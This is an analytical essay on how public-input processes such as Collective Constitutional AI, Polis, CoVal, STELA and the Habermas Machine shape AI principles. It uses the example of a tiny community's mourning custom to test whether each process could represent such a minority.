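Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran the best-documented attempt at a public constitution in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic categories. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. If all 5,000 community members lived in the United States, a random sample of this size would have about a 1.5 percent chance of including one of them. The screening would lower those odds if members had heard less about AI than other people.

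Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's short statements. Each person saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could add a statement of their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left only 275.

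The researchers ranked the statements by a score that rises with agreement across different groups of voters. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was using for its Claude models, which put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. After merging similar statements, they rewrote each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a public constitution of 75 principles.

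To test it, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on mathematics and language tests, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test of stereotypes. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so we don't know whether public input made the model serve any small group better.

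### How Polis decides who counts as a group

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software sorts voters. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table into a flat map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups. The software leaves out most people who voted fewer than seven times.

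The score for a statement, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$C = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when hardly anyone has voted.

Polis found two groups in the American process, with 708 and 386 members according to the published chart. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, perhaps because Polis counted some of them twice.) With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires about 85 percent agreement in both, or agreement from nearly everyone in one and 73 percent in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", but a bare majority in each group would have scored only about 0.26.

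The score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so a single group that rejects a statement can give it a low score. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents this on its page *Group Informed Consensus* as a protection for even "a single small group united in opposition". It also warns that the score can change a lot depending on which groups the software finds.

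Suppose three members of the community vote on the statement "The AI should always name the person who has died." All three disagree, while 90 percent of everyone else agrees. If Polis puts the three in the larger of its two groups, the statement passes with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.81 if they had agreed as often as everyone else. Blocking it from within that group would take a bloc of about 74 people who all disagreed. If Polis instead treats the three as a third group, their estimated rate of agreement is one in five, so the score falls to 0.16 and the statement fails.

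The three members would almost certainly not get a group of their own. For any given number of groups, the software chooses the division that puts people as close as possible to the centre of their group, measured by squared distance. Splitting the other 705 people down the middle would usually reduce that distance more than separating the three, unless the three were roughly 15 times as far from the centre as the middle of each half is. But they disagree with their neighbours on perhaps one statement in 275, and the map's two dimensions reflect only the largest disagreements among all the voters. The three would therefore be scattered on the map among people who share their views on censorship or politics.

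Records of other Polis conversations suggest that small opinion groups rarely appear. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 conversations with a median of 332 participants. Of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 85 had two groups and only three had five. The groups also depend on the order of events, because Polis starts each update from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Which minority gets a veto can therefore depend partly on when people voted.

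### A rule that only the community wants

The community wants to add a rule, and a veto can only block one. Suppose one of the three members submits "The AI should not write the names of people who have recently died." All three agree, and everybody else passes because they have no opinion.

In a pooled reward model with unlimited data, even a tiny group can decide the outcome if everyone else is indifferent. In Polis, that indifference gives the group's statement a low score, because a pass adds to $N_g$ but not to $A_g$ and so lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. The statement would score about 0.00001. Recognising the three as a separate group would not help, because the other two groups' rates of agreement would still be close to zero.

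In practice, few people would see the statement. The standard software picks the next statement to show at random, using weights from a formula that Gelauff gives. Other things being equal, a statement that its first five voters agreed with gets about 1,300 times the weight of one that all five passed on. This spares participants confusing statements, but it also means they rarely see ones that most people find unfamiliar.

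Moderators may have a similar effect. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that organisers rejected with others from the same conversations that received as many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because participants passed on them more often. Organisers may have been right to remove many of them, but a moderator who has never heard of the custom could easily mistake a statement about it for nonsense, or merge it into a general one about respect.

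### How disabled people got a principle

The public constitution does contain a principle for a minority. Participants suggested three statements about disabled people, which the researchers merged into a principle favouring the response that is most accessible to disabled people and adapts best to their needs. Anthropic's own constitution had no similar principle. To reach the cutoff, a statement needed the agreement of more than 70 percent of each opinion group, so many people who are not disabled must have supported it.

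The principle may also have affected the model. Huang and colleagues found a comparatively large drop in bias for disability. They say only that the principle "may explain" this, because they had no direct way to measure whether a model follows a principle.

This is good evidence that a minority can win without outvoting anyone, but weaker evidence that the 5,000 could. Disabled people are a large minority, most Americans know some of them, and people can easily imagine an accessible answer, whereas few have heard of a community that avoids using the names of its dead.

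The researchers' opening list included a statement closer to the community's situation, "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives", but it does not appear among the 75 principles. Neither does another opening statement about prioritising "the needs of marginalized communities". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public constitution alongside Anthropic's own, which has four principles about people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. Under one of them, the model should choose the response least likely to be harmful or offensive to "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort", which could well cover the name-free notice if the community is not Western. The closest principle in the public constitution is that the AI should be accepting of people of different races, ages and religions. In this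 case, the community gets more from the list company staff wrote than from the one a thousand Americans chose.

The community might do better by asking for something broader. "The AI should follow the mourning customs of the family it is writing for" concerns anyone who expects to arrange a funeral. If 86 percent of each group agreed with it, the score would be 0.74 and the principle would be included. The result would depend far less on the votes of three members than on somebody thinking of the statement and wording it so that other people saw the point.

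Even with a broadly worded principle, the AI judge applying it has to know that the family has such a custom, or the user has to mention it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out. This principle also would not cover the community's request that nobody be told the names of its dead. The public constitution has several principles about facts and accuracy and one about privacy, and these could conflict when a journalist asks about the ferry. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts.

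### OpenAI's survey and its four criteria

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports surveying a more international group of over 1,000 people about how its models should behave and comparing their views with its Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI staff decided what to do and adopted some changes.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) surveyed people to find out why they preferred some answers to others. Participants in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10, meaning "avoid this", to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

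This records the reason for a rater's preference, which an ordinary comparison leaves out. Our rater could write "Do not use the dead person's name" and give it a 10, so nobody would mistake her objection for a dislike of long sentences.

What happens to her criterion depends on the version of the dataset. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. To score an answer, it adds up the criteria the answer satisfies, each with the weight

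$$\text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

where $n$ is the number of people who rated it. Participants did not see one another's criteria, so hers would have a single rating and a weight of 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average would also have a weight of 10. For a lone dissenter this is remarkably generous, because nobody else gets a chance to vote her down. It is just as generous to someone who writes a cruel or careless criterion.

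The shorter version leaves out most disagreements. A language model, with human review, merges similar criteria and tries to keep up to four compatible ones with the highest average ratings. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for Islamic context, while another said to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The final four mention neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Her rating of 10 could in theory put her criterion near the top, but the merging step adjusts the ratings. Language models could also have removed her criterion earlier, when they discarded those they classified as unclear or largely irrelevant.

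The researchers then asked 982 people, some of them new, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer just over 60 percent of the time. Under either version, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs, and the two versions ordered about 90 percent of pairs the same way. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the short version preserves most of the signal. That is true for the crowd as a whole, but it also means that a developer could delete nearly every unusual criterion and see almost no change in the test results.

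### Choosing a fair set of statements

Some researchers want these processes to represent disagreement, not only find what everyone accepts. Polis also lists the comments with the most support, and *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that a bare majority can fill this list, just as it can fill every place in an approval vote. The paper recommends requiring the list to satisfy justified representation.

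*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tested this on two sessions of about 300 people on Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. Choosing eight comments under the condition significantly increased the number of people who approved of at least one. With eight comments and 300 people, the proportional quota is about 38 people, so the condition would still guarantee nothing to three members of the community.

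A set of existing comments can also miss an opinion that nobody has expressed clearly. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues use a language model to write new statements based on what participants said in their own words, and to predict how well each statement represents each person. They repeatedly look for a statement that strongly appeals to a large enough group, add it to the set and remove the people it represents from later rounds. In a trial with 100 Americans, most felt well represented by a set of five statements.

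With five statements for 100 people, each statement represents 20 of them. The language model could express the community's custom more clearly than a tired participant might, but the quota would still be 20 people. The statements also only describe what people think, so if one is in favor of naming the dead and another is against it, the developer still has to choose.

### Can reasons do what votes cannot?

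None of the processes described so far lets participants answer one another. Polis leaves out replies to discourage trolling and let more people take part, so someone who chooses "pass" on the community's statement never hears why it matters to the community. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" because it starts from isolated statements and ignores how people form opinions together. A Dutch civic association told Connor that it gave up on Polis after one experiment because it saw no connection between the statements the software presented as a consensus. The association thought that consensus required people to talk in person.

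A developer could start by talking with one community at a time. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with four under-represented groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latino people and Southeast Asians. The groups looked at examples of a language model's output and worked out what rules the model should follow. The researchers concluded that these discussions could bring out norms that people hold but haven't put into words.

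The method suits the community well because members could look at the two notices about the retired teacher and explain what was wrong with one of them, and nobody in the room could outvote them. But all four groups in the study have millions of members, and a developer has to know that a community exists before inviting it. The sessions also produce a rule for each group without settling what to do when the rules conflict.

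Other researchers have tried to write statements that people who disagree can all accept. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to draft such statements from the written opinions of a small group. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each draft, and the system used these predictions to pick the best one for the group. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to reject the result, so individual opinions had evidently affected the text.

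The Habermas Machine, described by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), adds a second round. The system drafts several statements, predicts how each group member would rank them and holds a simulated election among the drafts. Members then criticise the winner, and the system revises it in response. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. According to an analysis of the wording, successful statements included the dissenters' points while still respecting the majority's position.

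The rewriting is the most useful part for the community. Voters in Polis can only accept or reject "The AI should always name the person who has died." A group that heard our rater's objection could change it to "The AI should name the person who has died unless the family's customs say otherwise." This gives her the notice she wants and takes nothing away from the others, so they have little reason to refuse. She would only have to convince them that the custom exists and matters to her, not that it is right.

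The experiments didn't test whether one person could persuade a group to protect a custom that the others had never heard of. The questions were about British public policy, on which each side usually had plenty of supporters. People whose views moved closer together may also have been giving in to the majority. And some conflicts can't be settled by adding an exception. If the drowned man's parents and his widow were in the same group and disagreed about publishing his name, no wording could satisfy both.

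Someone from the community also has to be in the discussion. In a group of five, our rater has a fifth of the votes and can explain herself. But if an organiser divided the whole world into random groups of five, only about one group in 328,000 would include a member. The other groups would write their statements without hearing of the custom, and her group's statement would have to compete with theirs. A developer could invite members into more groups, as with oversampling, but fifty members can't attend thousands of discussions. A short recording of them explaining the custom could reach every group, if the community agreed to make it public.

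### Has public input changed a model that people use?

The clearest example of a public process changing the written principles behind a commercial product comes from the American constitution. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on it was experimental, but Anthropic later took a principle about respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. The vote did not bind Anthropic, however, and the company chose which principle to take.

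OpenAI's survey led to changes in the Model Spec, but no published test isolates the effect of those changes on the models. CoVal is further from deployment. OpenAI used it to score five versions of GPT-5 and presents it as an experimental way to study disagreement. *STELA*, the Habermas Machine and *Generative Social Choice* are research projects whose papers report no change to a deployed model.

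Company staff still write the most important documents. Anthropic calls its 2026 constitution "the final authority" on how Claude should behave, and any other training is supposed to be consistent with it. The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments while writing it, but did not put the text to a public vote. At OpenAI, public feedback can prompt changes to the Model Spec, but staff make the final decisions.

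That arrangement gives the public little power, but it may suit a very small community better than a vote would. A staff member who reads a clear account of the custom can add an example to the document without asking whether 85 percent of two opinion groups agree, and the community doesn't need a quota or a seat in a random sample. However, it depends on someone at the company reading the account and caring about it, and it has no remedy if nobody does. Staff can also remove the example from the next version.
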